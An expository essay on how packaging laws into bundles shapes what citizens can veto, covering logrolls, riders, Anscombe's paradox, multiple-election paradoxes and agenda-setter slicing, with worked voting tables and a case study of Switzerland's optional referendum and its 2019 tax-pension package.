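# Bundling, single-subject rules and partial vetoes: how packaging decides what citizens can block

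## What a bundle is and how it changes a veto

A popular veto is a vote by which citizens block or repeal a law that someone else, usually a parliament, has made. In a veto referendum, opponents of a new act trigger the vote by collecting enough signatures, and the whole electorate then decides whether the act stands. Egger and Magni-Berton (2026), in *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026*, describe referendums as extending the veto power of elected representatives to all voters. In an initiative, by contrast, citizens write the proposal themselves.

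Countries differ in when citizens can veto a law. *Direct Democracy* (Bulmer 2017), a guide for people who write constitutions, separates rejective referendums, which come before a law takes effect, from abrogative ones, which repeal a law already in force. In a recent case, Slovenia's National Assembly passed an act in July 2025 that let terminally ill adults request medical help to die. Opponents gathered 46,000 signatures, 6,000 more than they needed, and 53.4 percent of voters rejected the act on November 23. Egger and Magni-Berton report that the result suspended the act and barred parliament from returning to the issue for twelve months.

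When a veto succeeds, something else applies in place of the rejected law. In Slovenia, it was the law as it had stood before July. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, call this the status quo or fall-back position and show how much it matters. In their model, an "agenda setter", such as a school board, wants the largest budget it can get and proposes a single figure, which voters can only accept or reject.

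Suppose the deciding voter would most like to spend $10 million, and dislikes a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If rejection means a budget of $8 million, this voter will accept anything up to $12 million. The limit rises to $16 million if rejection means $4 million, and to $20 million if it means no money. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that while the fall-back is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve, and may raise it. They conclude that most voters can be better off when the board may levy some tax without asking them, because a No vote then no longer closes the schools.

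A veto also has a granularity, which is the smallest unit it can strike. Slovenian voters faced a yes-or-no choice on an entire act. Italian voters can vote to strike parts of a statute, and many American governors can strike a single item from a spending bill. Granularity matters because most laws do several things.

### Packages, logrolls and riders

A provision is one part of a law that could pass or fail alone. A package, or bundle, is several provisions put to a single yes-or-no decision. In November 2025, Maine voters rejected an initiative that combined a photo-identification rule for voting with new limits on absentee ballots. The vote was 63.9 to 36.1 percent, but the result doesn't show how either half would have done alone. Bulmer gives the example of the French referendum of 1961, which put independence for Algeria and the interim arrangements for governing it into one question.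 Parties that wanted independence but disliked the president's interim institutions could not vote for independence without them.

An omnibus bill joins many provisions on different matters. *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the US House of Representatives passed by 217 votes to 214 on February 3, 2026. It combined five spending bills on matters from defense to housing.

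Provisions that would fail on their own can pass as part of a package. In a logroll, minorities who each want one part of a bill vote for the whole. For example, members from one town want a bridge and members from another want a hospital, so together they pass a bill for both. A rider is an unpopular provision attached to a popular one so that both pass, such as a pay rise for legislators in a flood-relief bill.

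Voters can judge the parts of a bundle one at a time only if their preferences are separable. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) defines a voter's preferences as separable if, for every proposal, the voter always wants it accepted or always wants it rejected, whatever happens to the others. Most people could decide about closing schools on Lincoln's birthday without knowing whether the town will build a library. But a voter who wants a new bus line only if a parking charge pays for it does not have separable preferences. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that when voters have such preferences, separate majority votes can produce the outcome that every voter likes least. The examples below assume separable preferences, so no voter's opinion of one provision depends on whether another passes.

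### Three voters and two projects

A logroll is not always bad, even though it passes what a majority opposes. The law professor Richard Hasen and the economist John Matsusaka give a small example in *Some Skepticism About the “Separable Preferences” Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (2010), in which three voters consider two projects, A and B. The numbers show how much each voter gains or loses, and doing nothing is worth zero to everyone.

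| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | −1 | −1 | 98 |
| Project B | −1 | 100 | −1 | 98 |
| Both | 99 | 99 | −2 | 196 |

Both projects fail if the group votes on them separately, because voters 2 and 3 reject A and voters 1 and 3 reject B. Each time, two people avoid a loss of 1 and a third forgoes a gain of 100. If the group votes on both projects together, they pass. Voter 1 accepts a loss of 1 on B to gain 100 from A, voter 2 accepts a loss of 1 on A to gain 100 from B, and only voter 3 votes No. The group ends up 196 better off. Hasen and Matsusaka add that the result also respects majority rule in one sense, since two of the three voters prefer having both projects to having neither.

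In the veto version of this example, a legislature has enacted A and B in one law, and the three voters may strike it. If the smallest unit they can strike is the whole law, the veto fails by two votes to one and the total gain of 196 survives. If they can strike each project separately, they strike both, each by two votes to one, and the gain falls to zero, even though no voter's preferences have changed. The finer veto undoes a bargain that gave two of the voters 99 each and left the third only 2 worse off.

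But the same arithmetic can run the other way. Leave every number in the table alone except voter 3's loss from project A, and make that loss 300 instead of 1. Voter 3 now loses 301 from the package, the other two still gain 99 each, and the total is a loss of 103. The vote does not move. Voter 3 was already voting No and has only one No to cast, so the package still passes by two to one and a whole-law veto still fails. Here the finer veto does good: it strikes both projects and returns the group to zero. (It would do still better to keep B, which is worth 98 in total, but a majority opposes B as well.)

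A majority for a package doesn't prove a net gain, because a ballot counts how many people gain, not how much. Hasen and Matsusaka accept that some logrolls do harm, but they object to the assumption that most do, because they see no evidence for it. The sums in the example also assume that an observer can measure one person's gain and compare it with another's loss, and nobody running a referendum has such numbers. The example shows that good logrolls are possible, but not how common they are.

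### How a rider spends a surplus

A rider works differently. The legal scholar Michael Gilbert gave the standard illustration in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006). In a legislature of ten members, three form a committee that controls which bills on a certain matter reach the floor. All ten members like provision A, but only the three on the committee like provision B.

| | Each of the 7 other members | Each of the 3 committee members | Total for all ten |
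|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5 | 3 | 44 |
| B alone | −4 | 5 | −13 |
| A and B together | 1 | 8 | 31 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If voted on separately, A passes unanimously and B loses by seven to three. The committee therefore sends both to the floor as one bill, under rules that forbid amendments. The seven who oppose B would much rather have A alone, but they can't vote for that. They vote Yes because the bundle is worth 1 to them and rejecting it is worth 0.

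In the table, provision A gives each of the seven a surplus of 5 over the fall-back, so whoever writes the bill can add something they dislike. A rider that reduces the surplus by 4 still leaves them better off with the bill, but one that reduces it by more than 5 sinks the bill. Romer and Rosenthal's point about the fall-back also applies here, because if going without A became more painful, the surplus would grow and the committee could attach something worse.

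Congress provided an unusually clear example of bundling in November 2025. The bill that ended a long government shutdown included a clause that let senators sue for $500,000 if investigators obtained their phone records without telling them. *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government* (Freking and Jalonick, 2025) reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, added the clause in the final hours before passage. Several Republicans on the House Rules Committee objected angrily but said they had to support the package, because removing the clause would have sent the bill back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown, according to CBS News in *House votes to repeal shutdown deal provision allowing $500,000 lawsuits from senators*. When the alternative was a closed government, the package could include a great deal that members opposed and still pass.

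A week after the package passed, the House voted on the clause by itself and chose to repeal it, with no votes against, but the repeal stalled in the Senate. In January 2026 the House voted 427 to 0 to attach the repeal to spending bills that Congress had to pass by the end of the month, as Bloomberg Government described in *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). On February 3 the repeal became law as part of a larger bill, as the clause had, according to a press release from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law* (2026).

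### Why Gilbert treats riders as the worse problem

Gilbert argues that riding and logrolling are different practices, although courts and commentators had mostly treated riding as a kind of logrolling. He credits an earlier scholar, Daniel Lowenstein, with first noticing why they differ. In a logroll, each side accepts something it dislikes in return for something it wants, so every participant, and therefore a majority, ends up better off. A rider's supporters use their control of procedure to attach it to a popular provision, and they give its opponents nothing in return. The majority ends up worse off than it would have been with the popular provision alone.

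Gilbert measures the logroll against doing nothing and the rider against A alone. The choice of baseline matters, because compared with doing nothing, the seven members in the table also gain, if only by 1. Both baselines are fair because each is what would have happened without the package. In the three-voter example, neither project could have passed alone, so the alternative to the logroll was nothing. In the committee example, A would have passed anyway, because the committee members want it too and have no reason to hold it back.

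That last condition can change the classification. If the committee had been willing to kill A unless it got B, releasing A would have been a concession, and Gilbert would call the same bill, with the same votes, a logroll. An observer can't tell the two apart without knowing what the drafters would otherwise have done, and drafters have good reason to bluff. The senators' clause could count as either, depending on the chamber. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, told reporters that his side agreed to it for protection against similar treatment by the Trump administration, which sounds like a bargain. House members got nothing comparable from the senators who wanted the clause, but their own Speaker promised them a later vote to repeal it.

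Gilbert considers the objection that every rider is part of a larger deal in which members let their leaders attach a few favors to bills in return for running the chamber. Gilbert replies that this defense would excuse any number of riders of any size, but at some point the leaders attach more than the members agreed to.

The arithmetic does not show that riders do more harm than logrolls. If B were worth 10 to each committee member instead of 5, the bill with the rider would total 46, against 44 for A alone. If B instead imposed a loss of 20 on each of two of the seven members, the bill would still pass, by eight to two, and the total would drop just below zero. Gilbert concedes that both practices can raise or lower total welfare and that courts cannot sort the good cases from the bad. The case against riders is a presumption about how the two practices tend to work. Logrolling lets the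 losers of one deal join the next, it gives minorities something to trade, and legislators could be expected to ban it if it regularly hurt most of them. Riding lets a few well-placed people take a benefit at the majority's expense. The presumption is reasonable, but Gilbert offers no count of actual riders or logrolls to support it.

It also depends on features of a legislature that an electorate lacks. In Gilbert's example of a harmful logroll, two members gain 35 between them and a third loses 50. The third member can break it up because she would offer up to 50 in future votes and favors, and one of the partners would defect for anything above 17. Gilbert predicts that logrolls will do harm more often as such bargaining gets harder. It is nearly impossible among millions of strangers casting secret ballots. That may help explain why Gilbert took a harder line on initiatives, where no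 legislature has bargained over the text. Cooter and Gilbert's *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka* (2010) defends a test that aims to eliminate logrolls as well as riders.

A popular veto falls somewhere between these cases. Representatives may have bargained over the law at length, but the voters who judge it afterwards, like members who may not amend, can only accept or reject the text. Depending on the veto, they vote on it as a whole or in parts.

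### Two errors of a coarse veto

Suppose the ten people in Gilbert's table are citizens who can veto only whole laws, and the legislature has enacted A and B together. The seven who dislike B leave the law alone because striking B would also mean losing A. If they could veto single provisions, they would strike B by seven votes to three and keep A, and the total would rise from 31 to 44.

If each of the seven loses 6 from B instead of 4, the error reverses. The package now leaves each of them 1 worse off than the fall-back, so they veto it. Their veto also blocks provision A, which all ten people wanted.

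A drafter who knew exactly what voters wanted would never let them reject the bundle, because a rejected law gives the drafter nothing. The agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model has that knowledge and always asks for as much as voters will accept. Real drafters have to guess, and sometimes they put too much in the bill. The loss of the good part may be temporary, since a legislature can pass it again later, but someone has to be willing to do so, and in Slovenia the law imposed a year's wait.

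The Slovenian vote may be an example of this error. In a consultative vote in June 2024, 55 percent of voters supported legislation on assisted dying. Seventeen months later, a majority rejected the act that parliament had written. Some of them may have supported the principle but disliked a condition in the text. Others may have changed their minds during a campaign in which the Catholic Church backed the opponents, and different people may have turned out. Because the ballot covered the whole act, all of these voters were recorded as a No, and the result can't show which explanation is right.

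## When voting on parts and voting on the whole give different results

An act like Slovenia's can fail a vote on the whole even when a majority likes each of its provisions. This can happen even if every voter has separable preferences and votes honestly.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this problem, now called Anscombe's paradox, in 1976. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three yes-or-no issues. Here, the issues represent three provisions of one law. A plus means the voter wants the provision, and a minus means the voter opposes it.

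| | Provision 1 | Provision 2 | Provision 3 | Vote on the whole law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | + | − | − | No |
| Voter 2 | − | + | − | No |
| Voter 3 | − | − | + | No |
| Voter 4 | + | + | + | Yes |
| Voter 5 | + | + | + | Yes |
| Result | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | fails 2–3 |

Voters support each provision by three to two. But suppose they care equally about all three provisions and support a law if they like more than half of it. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each like one provision and dislike two, so they vote No and the law is rejected. A legislature that followed the majority on every provision would therefore lose a veto referendum. If citizens could veto single provisions instead, they would strike none.

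The table has nine pluses and six minuses, so most of the opinions in it favor the law. But six of the pluses belong to voters 4 and 5, who would have voted Yes with only two each. The other three belong to three different voters, who each needed two to vote Yes.

Carl Wagner's "rule of three-fourths" gives a condition that rules the paradox out. If the winning side's share of the vote, averaged over all the issues, is at least three quarters, a majority of voters can't disagree with most of the results. In the table the average is three fifths. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to disagree with more than half of the decisions. Those disagreements alone make up more than a quarter of all the opinions, so the average winning share must be below three quarters.

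The paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41 percent of the issues, a result by Laffond and Lainé that Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) mention in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*. Both conditions require an electorate that largely agrees, but the laws that provoke veto referendums tend to divide people.

### How little a vote on the whole reveals

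If popular parts can make an unpopular law, the vote on a law may be a poor guide to what people think of its parts. In *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023) work out how poor a guide it can be. They assume, as in Anscombe's example, that voters have separable preferences, care equally about every provision and vote sincerely. One of their examples has seven voters and nine provisions.

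| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Whole law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | − | − | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | No |
| Voter 2 | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | − | − | No |
| Voter 3 | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | − | No |
| Voter 4 | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | No |
| Voter 5 | − | − | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | No |
| Voter 6 | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | No |
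| Voter 7 | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | No |
| In favor | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All seven voters would veto this law, because each of them likes four of its nine provisions and dislikes five. Yet seven of the provisions have majority support. The law fails because everyone dislikes the other two. An observer who saw only the unanimous vote against it would probably conclude that the legislature had misread the public on nearly everything.

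The general result comes from counting pluses. Let n be the number of voters, m the number of provisions and s the number of people who vote Yes on the whole law, with n and m odd to avoid ties. Each Yes voter must like at least (m + 1)/2 provisions, so the Yes voters supply at least s(m + 1)/2 pluses. Each provision can collect (n − 1)/2 pluses and still lack a majority, which means the law can absorb m(n − 1)/2 pluses without containing a single popular provision. Only pluses beyond that number force a provision over the line, and once over it, a provision can soak up another (n + 1)/2. So the number of provisions with majority support is at least

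(s(m + 1) − m(n − 1)) / (n + 1),

rounded up, or zero if the result is negative. For most values of s it is negative. In a large electorate it turns positive only when the Yes share exceeds m/(m + 1), which gives the following thresholds.

| Provisions in the law | Yes share above which at least one provision must have majority support |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 15 | 94% |
| 21 | 95% |

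A law with fifteen provisions could thus win 90 percent of the vote without containing anything that a majority wants. Even a unanimous Yes would guarantee majority support for only two of the fifteen. The same thresholds apply to opposition when a law is voted down. Jones and colleagues describe a fifteen-part bundle that only 3 of 21 voters support, although a majority may favor every part. Slovenia's 53.4 percent is far below any of these figures, and even a landslide would not have shown what a majority thought of each part.

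These extreme cases depend on careful placement of each plus and minus, so Jones and colleagues also generated voters at random. In their least favorable model, every opinion is a coin flip. They score a decision from −1 to 1 by subtracting the number of opinions it goes against from the number it satisfies, then dividing by the total. The expected score of a single vote on everything is 2/(π√(nm)), or about 0.006 for 101 voters and 101 provisions. It is above zero because a group tends to accept bundles that it mostly likes and reject those that it mostly dislikes. The score rises quickly once opinion leans one way. If about 60 percent of voters support each provision, the bundle passes, each provision would also pass on its own, and the score is 0.2 under either method.

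Jones and colleagues go further than this supports when they write that a high proportion of existing law would not win a majority if it were divided into its components. Their bounds show only that such a result is possible, and their simulations suggest that bundles not designed to mislead do slightly more good than harm. Establishing how much of the law depends on bundling would require empirical evidence as well as mathematics.

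### How far a drafter must give way

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer consider a drafter who knows what the majority wants on every issue but needs voters to approve the whole package. They ask how many of the majority's wishes the drafter has to abandon. In their model, voters support a package if it matches their views on more than half of the issues, and leaving out a provision counts as a match for anyone who opposes it.

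In Anscombe's example, dropping one provision is enough to pass the package, even though a majority supports that provision. If the drafter drops provision 3, voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 each get their way on two issues out of three. Only voter 3 objects, so the package wins by four to one instead of losing by three to two. By symmetry, dropping either of the other provisions also works.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that, with t issues, there is always a compromise package that departs from the majority on at most (t − 1)/2 of them, rounded down, and has at least as many supporters as opponents. It has strictly more supporters unless the electorate is split exactly evenly on every issue. They show that the expected margin of a package chosen suitably at random near the majority's wishes can't be negative, so at least one such package doesn't lose.

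With eleven issues, a drafter never has to give up more than five of the majority's positions to get a package passed, but some electorates require all five. Suppose ten of 21 voters want all eleven provisions, and the other eleven voters want just one each, all different. Each provision then has eleven supporters and ten opponents. But any package that keeps seven or more provisions loses by eleven to ten, because each voter who wants only one provision disagrees with the package on most of the eleven issues. A package of six wins by sixteen to five, so the drafter has to drop five provisions that each have majority support.

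A computer can find a package within the guaranteed limit in time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding the best package is much harder. Even deciding whether a package can come one issue closer to the majority than the guarantee is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. This matters less for a short law, because twenty provisions make about a million possible packages, and a computer can test them all if it has everyone's opinions.

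The theorem does not carry over directly to a veto referendum. A voter who supports a package when it matches most of their views is in effect comparing it with its exact opposite, but in a veto referendum the alternative is the old law. If the legislature enacted only provisions 1 and 2, voters 1 and 2 would each like one provision and dislike the other, and might stay at home. The law would still survive, but by two to one instead of the four to one in the model.

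Equal weights are an even bigger simplification. People often care far more about one provision than the others, as in the earlier example of projects A and B. If voter 1 in Anscombe's table gives provision 1 more weight than the other two together, that voter switches to Yes and the law passes by three to two. Baharav and colleagues extend the theory to allow for this, and the results depend on whether voters agree about what matters:

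- If all voters share the same weights, there is always a package that at least ties and that agrees with the majority on issues carrying more than half of the total weight.
- If voters use even two different sets of weights, the guarantee disappears. Baharav and colleagues construct electorates in which every package that can survive a vote is arbitrarily far from the majority's wishes.

The three-fourths rule holds in both cases if the average accounts for the weights. But the second case is surely more common. Baharav and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey that found large partisan differences in which issues Americans consider important.

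### Combinations that nobody chose

Separate votes also have a weakness, because they can produce a combination that no voter chose. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, consider voters who answer yes (Y) or no (N) to three measures on one ballot, which makes eight possible combinations. The combination that wins when each measure is counted separately can be the one that the fewest people voted for. For example, if three voters choose YYN, YNY and NYY, each measure passes by two to one and the result is YYY, which none of them chose. With thirteen voters, the winning combination can be the only one that gets no votes. Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, adds that all the combinations close to the winning one can have no votes either.

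The paradox can arise whatever voters want and whether or not they vote sincerely, because it concerns only how officials count ballots. In a preprint of the paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found it in a real election, using images of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots from November 1990, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Nobody voted for the combination that won in the county. Nearly all combinations had to go unused, because 28 yes-or-no questions have more than 268 million possible sets of answers.

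A smaller group of measures makes a fairer test. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker looked at three environmental measures from the same ballot, each authorizing hundreds of millions of dollars in bonds. County voters favored the forest and park measures and opposed the water projects measure. Only 5.9 percent voted for exactly that combination, while 25.8 percent voted for all three and 25.3 percent voted against all three. Brams and colleagues call the outcome a dubious compromise.

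Whether the result was bad depends on preferences that the ballots don't record. Someone who wanted all three measures might have been content with two. In the three-voter example, if each voter wants two of the measures, dislikes the third and has separable preferences, then passing all three gives everyone two wins and one loss, which is a decent result. But *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, describes three roommates who vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. They like all three ideas but can't afford them all. Suppose each most wants a different pair and would hate to overspend. They cast the same ballots as before, YYN, YNY and NYY, and every purchase passes by two to one, so the roommates end up with the outcome each of them likes least.

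### When one provision depends on another

The roommates' preferences are not separable, because the value of the grill depends on what else they buy. The earlier results in this section do not cover such cases, which are common in legislation. Brams and colleagues give the example of one measure that lengthens prison sentences and another that builds prisons. A voter who thinks prisons are already overcrowded may want both or neither, and would least like longer sentences without new prisons.

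*Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, by Xia, Lang and Ying, has an example useful for comparing vetoes, in which five voters must decide on a swimming pool and a tennis court.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | Pool only | Court only | Neither | Both |
| Voters 3 and 4 | Court only | Pool only | Neither | Both |
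| Voter 5 | Both | Pool only | Court only | Neither |

Suppose a council has approved the pool and the court in one law, and citizens may veto it. If they vote on the whole law, four of the five would rather have neither project than both, so they strike it down by four to one. If they vote on each project separately and at the same time, they have to guess whether the other project will survive. Xia and colleagues follow earlier work in assuming that voters are optimistic and vote for their favorite combination. Voters 1, 2 and 5 then keep the pool, voters 3, 4 and 5 keep the court, and both projects survive by three to two. Separate votes therefore leave four of the five voters with their last choice, while a vote on the whole law would have given them their third.

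Announcing one result before holding the other vote would help. Once the voters know that the pool is staying, everyone except voter 5 votes to strike the court. The outcome is the pool alone, which is the first or second choice of all five. Lacy and Niou show that voting in sequence and trading votes both always avoid a combination that would lose to every other one head to head, as the pool and the court together do here. They point out that legislatures can do both more easily than electorates can.

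Voting on issues one at a time does not always solve the problem. Xia and colleagues give an example with three issues in which optimistic voters, taking the issues in turn, still reach a combination that would lose to all but one of the others. The method works better if the issues can be ordered so that each voter's view of an issue depends only on issues already settled. For example, a vote on a parking charge could come before a vote on the bus line it would fund. The pool and the court have no such order, because four voters' opinions of each depend on the other. Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*, suggest repeating the whole vote so that people can revise their ballots after seeing earlier results.

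Voters may also be less naive than the example assumes. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, model strategic voters, who consider how the other issues are likely to go if their own vote is decisive. If voters 1 and 2 expect the court to survive, they should vote against the pool even though it is in their favorite combination. That would leave only the court, their second choice. But they need to guess correctly what everyone else will do.

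Brams and colleagues count 24 ways to rank the four outcomes of two measures, only eight of which are separable. With three measures, 384 of 40,320 rankings are separable, less than one percent. But these counts give every ranking equal weight, including many that hardly anyone would hold. Jones and colleagues cite survey research by Dean Lacy that found preferences to be separable more often than not, even on related issues.

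Money is probably the most common reason that a voter's preference on one part of a measure depends on what happens to the other parts. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) shows in a mathematical model that concern about the total cost makes preferences non-separable in all but the most extreme cases. It is therefore safer to assume separable preferences for a law that regulates several unrelated things than for one that spends from a single budget.

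Separate votes have a strong advantage when preferences are separable. According to a theorem in *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, if one combination would beat every other head to head, separate votes select it. But there may be no such combination. In Anscombe's table, the combination of majority choices loses to its exact opposite, and no other combination beats all its rivals either.

### A proposer who chooses where to cut

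Someone has to decide whether ten provisions go into one law, two laws or ten, and that person may have a stake in the result. Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia's *Slicing and Bundling* (2017) is part of the research on strategic actors who group issues to maximize their own utility. Where citizens can veto only whole laws, the grouping also determines which provisions they can strike only together.

Splitting a law into two parts and voting on each separately can let every provision survive, even when voters would reject the law as a whole. Jones and colleagues construct an example with fifteen provisions and seven voters, who fall into three groups.

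| | Provisions 1–7 | Provisions 8–15 | All fifteen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters | Like all 7 | Dislike all 8 | 7 liked, 8 disliked: No |
| Three voters | Dislike all 7 | Like 7, dislike 1 | 7 liked, 8 disliked: No |
| One voter | Likes all 7 | Likes all 8 | 15 liked: Yes |
| Result | passes 4–3 | passes 4–3 | fails 1–6 |

Voters would veto the fifteen provisions by six to one if they were packaged as a single law. If the provisions were split into two laws, both would survive and all fifteen provisions would take effect, because the one voter who likes everything would join one group to save the first law and the other group to save the second. When Jones and colleagues split random bundles in two at random, the split reversed the decision on every provision in roughly 3 to 9 percent of cases, depending on the numbers of voters and provisions.

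Voters may strike a law made up of popular provisions and keep one made up of unpopular provisions, even when a fair-minded drafter separated them hoping for the reverse. Jones and colleagues build an example with 13 voters and 21 provisions. The law with the eleven popular provisions gets two votes in favor, and the law with the ten unpopular ones gets ten.

On average, however, dividing a bundle at random helps. In the coin-flip model, a random division into k parts multiplies the bundle's expected score by the square root of k, so four smaller laws do about twice as well as one large one. But a deliberately chosen division can hurt the majority. Jones and colleagues imagine a hostile agenda setter who has no vote, wants the minority position on every issue and may group the issues freely. For random electorates with thirteen issues, they searched every way of dividing the issues into groups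 of odd size. Almost every electorate had some division that defeated the majority on more than two thirds of the issues, and in the worst case the majority lost on twelve of the thirteen.

They then tried this on real opinions from a 2020 survey of American voters, using eleven questions on which people disagreed, such as a ban on assault-style weapons, immigration levels and higher taxes on millionaires. From the respondents who took a side on all eleven, they drew 1,000 imaginary committees of ten Democrats, ten Republicans and eleven others. In every committee, the setter could find a division that made the majority lose on more issues than it won, usually seven or eight of the eleven. In one committee, the majority got its way only on free trade agreements.

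The experiment is good evidence that the problem does not depend on artificial voters, but its design makes the setter's job easier. Jones and colleagues dropped the four questions with the most agreement, on which a majority would have been hardest to defeat. They also excluded everyone who was neutral on any of the remaining questions, which left about a tenth of the original sample. The committee members cared equally about all eleven issues, so none could base their vote on the one issue that mattered most to them.

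The setter also needs complete information. A division that defeats one electorate may fail with another, so the setter must know how each voter combines opinions across issues. Polls that report support for each provision separately do not show this. Jones and colleagues observe that congressional committee chairs probably know a great deal about their members' preferences. A drafter who faces millions of voters usually knows much less.

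## Switzerland: citizens can reject a law only as a whole

Any federal act that Swiss lawmakers pass can go to a popular vote. Voters who object to a single provision must then decide whether they dislike it enough to reject the whole act.

### How the optional referendum works

The Swiss call their veto referendum optional because it takes place only if someone demands it. Under Article 141 of the federal constitution, opponents of an act passed by parliament have 100 days from its publication to collect 50,000 signatures, roughly one percent of the electorate. Any eight cantons can also demand a vote. The right covers all federal acts, emergency acts that last more than a year, some parliamentary decrees, and important treaties, such as those to join an international organisation.

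An ordinary act does not take effect until the 100 days have run out or voters have approved it. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, thinks this helps opponents because voters are more willing to oppose a law they have never seen applied. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* reproduces the Commission's comment. A simple majority decides. If No wins, the old law stays in force and parliament may try again.

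Unlike voters in Oregon, Swiss opponents of a law cannot single out a section at any stage. The signature sheet and the ballot both refer to the entire act.

### Unity of subject matter

Swiss law does forbid a single ballot question from combining matters that have no real connection. This principle, called unity of subject matter, is similar to American single-subject rules. *Bundesgesetz über die Steuerreform und die AHV-Finanzierung* (2018), an opinion from the Bundesamt für Justiz, the federal government's legal office, explains that the constitution states the principle expressly only for partial constitutional revisions. These include popular initiatives, since Swiss citizens cannot propose ordinary federal acts. But courts and scholars also derive the principle from a general guarantee, covering every ballot, that voters can form their opinions freely and express them without distortion.

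The office quotes a test from the law professor Pierre Tschannen. Provisions belong together if they share a theme, serve a single aim, or are related as means and end, but not if the link between them is artificial or exists only to win the vote.

For ordinary acts, the office favors a looser version of the test. A small committee can write an initiative without much debate, and parliament must then put the text to voters unchanged. An act, by contrast, goes through public consultation, committees and two chambers, a process meant to produce compromises. The office also cites an argument by Jürg Niehans that a strict rule can keep voters from expressing their preferences. Someone who wants measure A only if measure B also passes can express that clearly only if the ballot combines them. This is the problem of non-separable preferences again, here as an argument for the package.

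The Federal Supreme Court applies the principle strictly to the cantons. In Neuchâtel, the cantonal parliament passed a cut in company taxes and a law to expand childcare, with a clause that neither could take effect without the other. The canton's government argued that both improved conditions for the economy. The court replied that many other laws did the same, and found that the link violated voters' rights. It also rejected a law in Appenzell Ausserrhoden that combined spending a one-off windfall from central bank gold with a lasting tax reform.

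No court can strike down a federal act on these grounds, so the federal parliament has to police itself, which it does unevenly. In 2015 a bill on debt collection also contained unrelated corrections to the code of civil procedure. One member asked how officials would word the ballot if opponents disliked only one of the two laws, but the lower house kept the bill together by 94 votes to 92. In 2016 the government instead split a package of savings, presenting a reform of the agency that supervises foundations as a separate bill, which both chambers declined to consider. The Staatspolitische Kommission des Ständerates (2020), a committee of the upper house, said it was unclear whether parliament regards the principle as binding on federal acts.

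### Two defeats and a package

The question became urgent in 2017, when voters rejected two reforms. In February, 59 percent voted against a reform of corporate taxes. In September, about 53 percent voted against a reform of the state pension, which was itself a package that raised the retirement age for women from 64 to 65 and added 70 francs a month to new pensions.

The government then drafted a new tax bill and added higher child allowances to make it more acceptable. In May 2018 a committee of the upper house replaced the allowances with extra pension funding from higher payroll contributions and a larger federal subsidy. The plan was to put one franc into the pension fund for each franc of lost tax revenue. The committee gave the Bundesamt für Justiz six days to say whether the combination was lawful.

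The office called the bill a borderline case. Company taxes and pension contributions are different subjects, and the link between them looked doubtful by the standard the court applies to cantons. The bill resembled the Neuchâtel package, which had also paired a tax cut for companies with a social benefit. But it changed only how pensions were funded, and the office found it defensible to treat the money as social compensation for the tax cuts. The office added that voters could express their views better if parliament passed two separate acts.

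Parliament passed one act in September 2018. Opponents gathered the signatures for a referendum, and on May 19, 2019, about 66 percent of voters approved the act. The Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen estimated in *Steuer-AHV-Vorlage* (2019) that the act would shrink the pension scheme's funding gap for the 2020s from about 53 billion francs to 23 billion.

The press called the deal a *Kuhhandel*, literally a cow trade, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Ausgewählte Beiträge der Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics. Scherr, writing from the left in *Wie süss ist das AHV-Zückerli wirklich*, said hardly anyone denied it was one. The law professor René Rhinow objected on legal grounds in a debate with a colleague, Andreas Kley, in the magazine *plädoyer* (Rhinow and Kley, 2019). He argued that voters should not have to approve something they do not want in order to get something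 they do. Kley agreed that the two subjects were fundamentally different, but thought parliament was allowed to combine them.

The government argued that each half of the package answered an objection from 2017. In the official voting booklet, *Steuerreform und AHV-Finanzierung*, the Bundesrat, the seven-member federal government, said that the tax reform was fairer and that the pension money provided "social balance". It called the whole a good compromise. It also warned that without the act, other countries would retaliate against Swiss tax privileges and that pensions would run short of money within a few years. With this warning, it appealed to the fall-back, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

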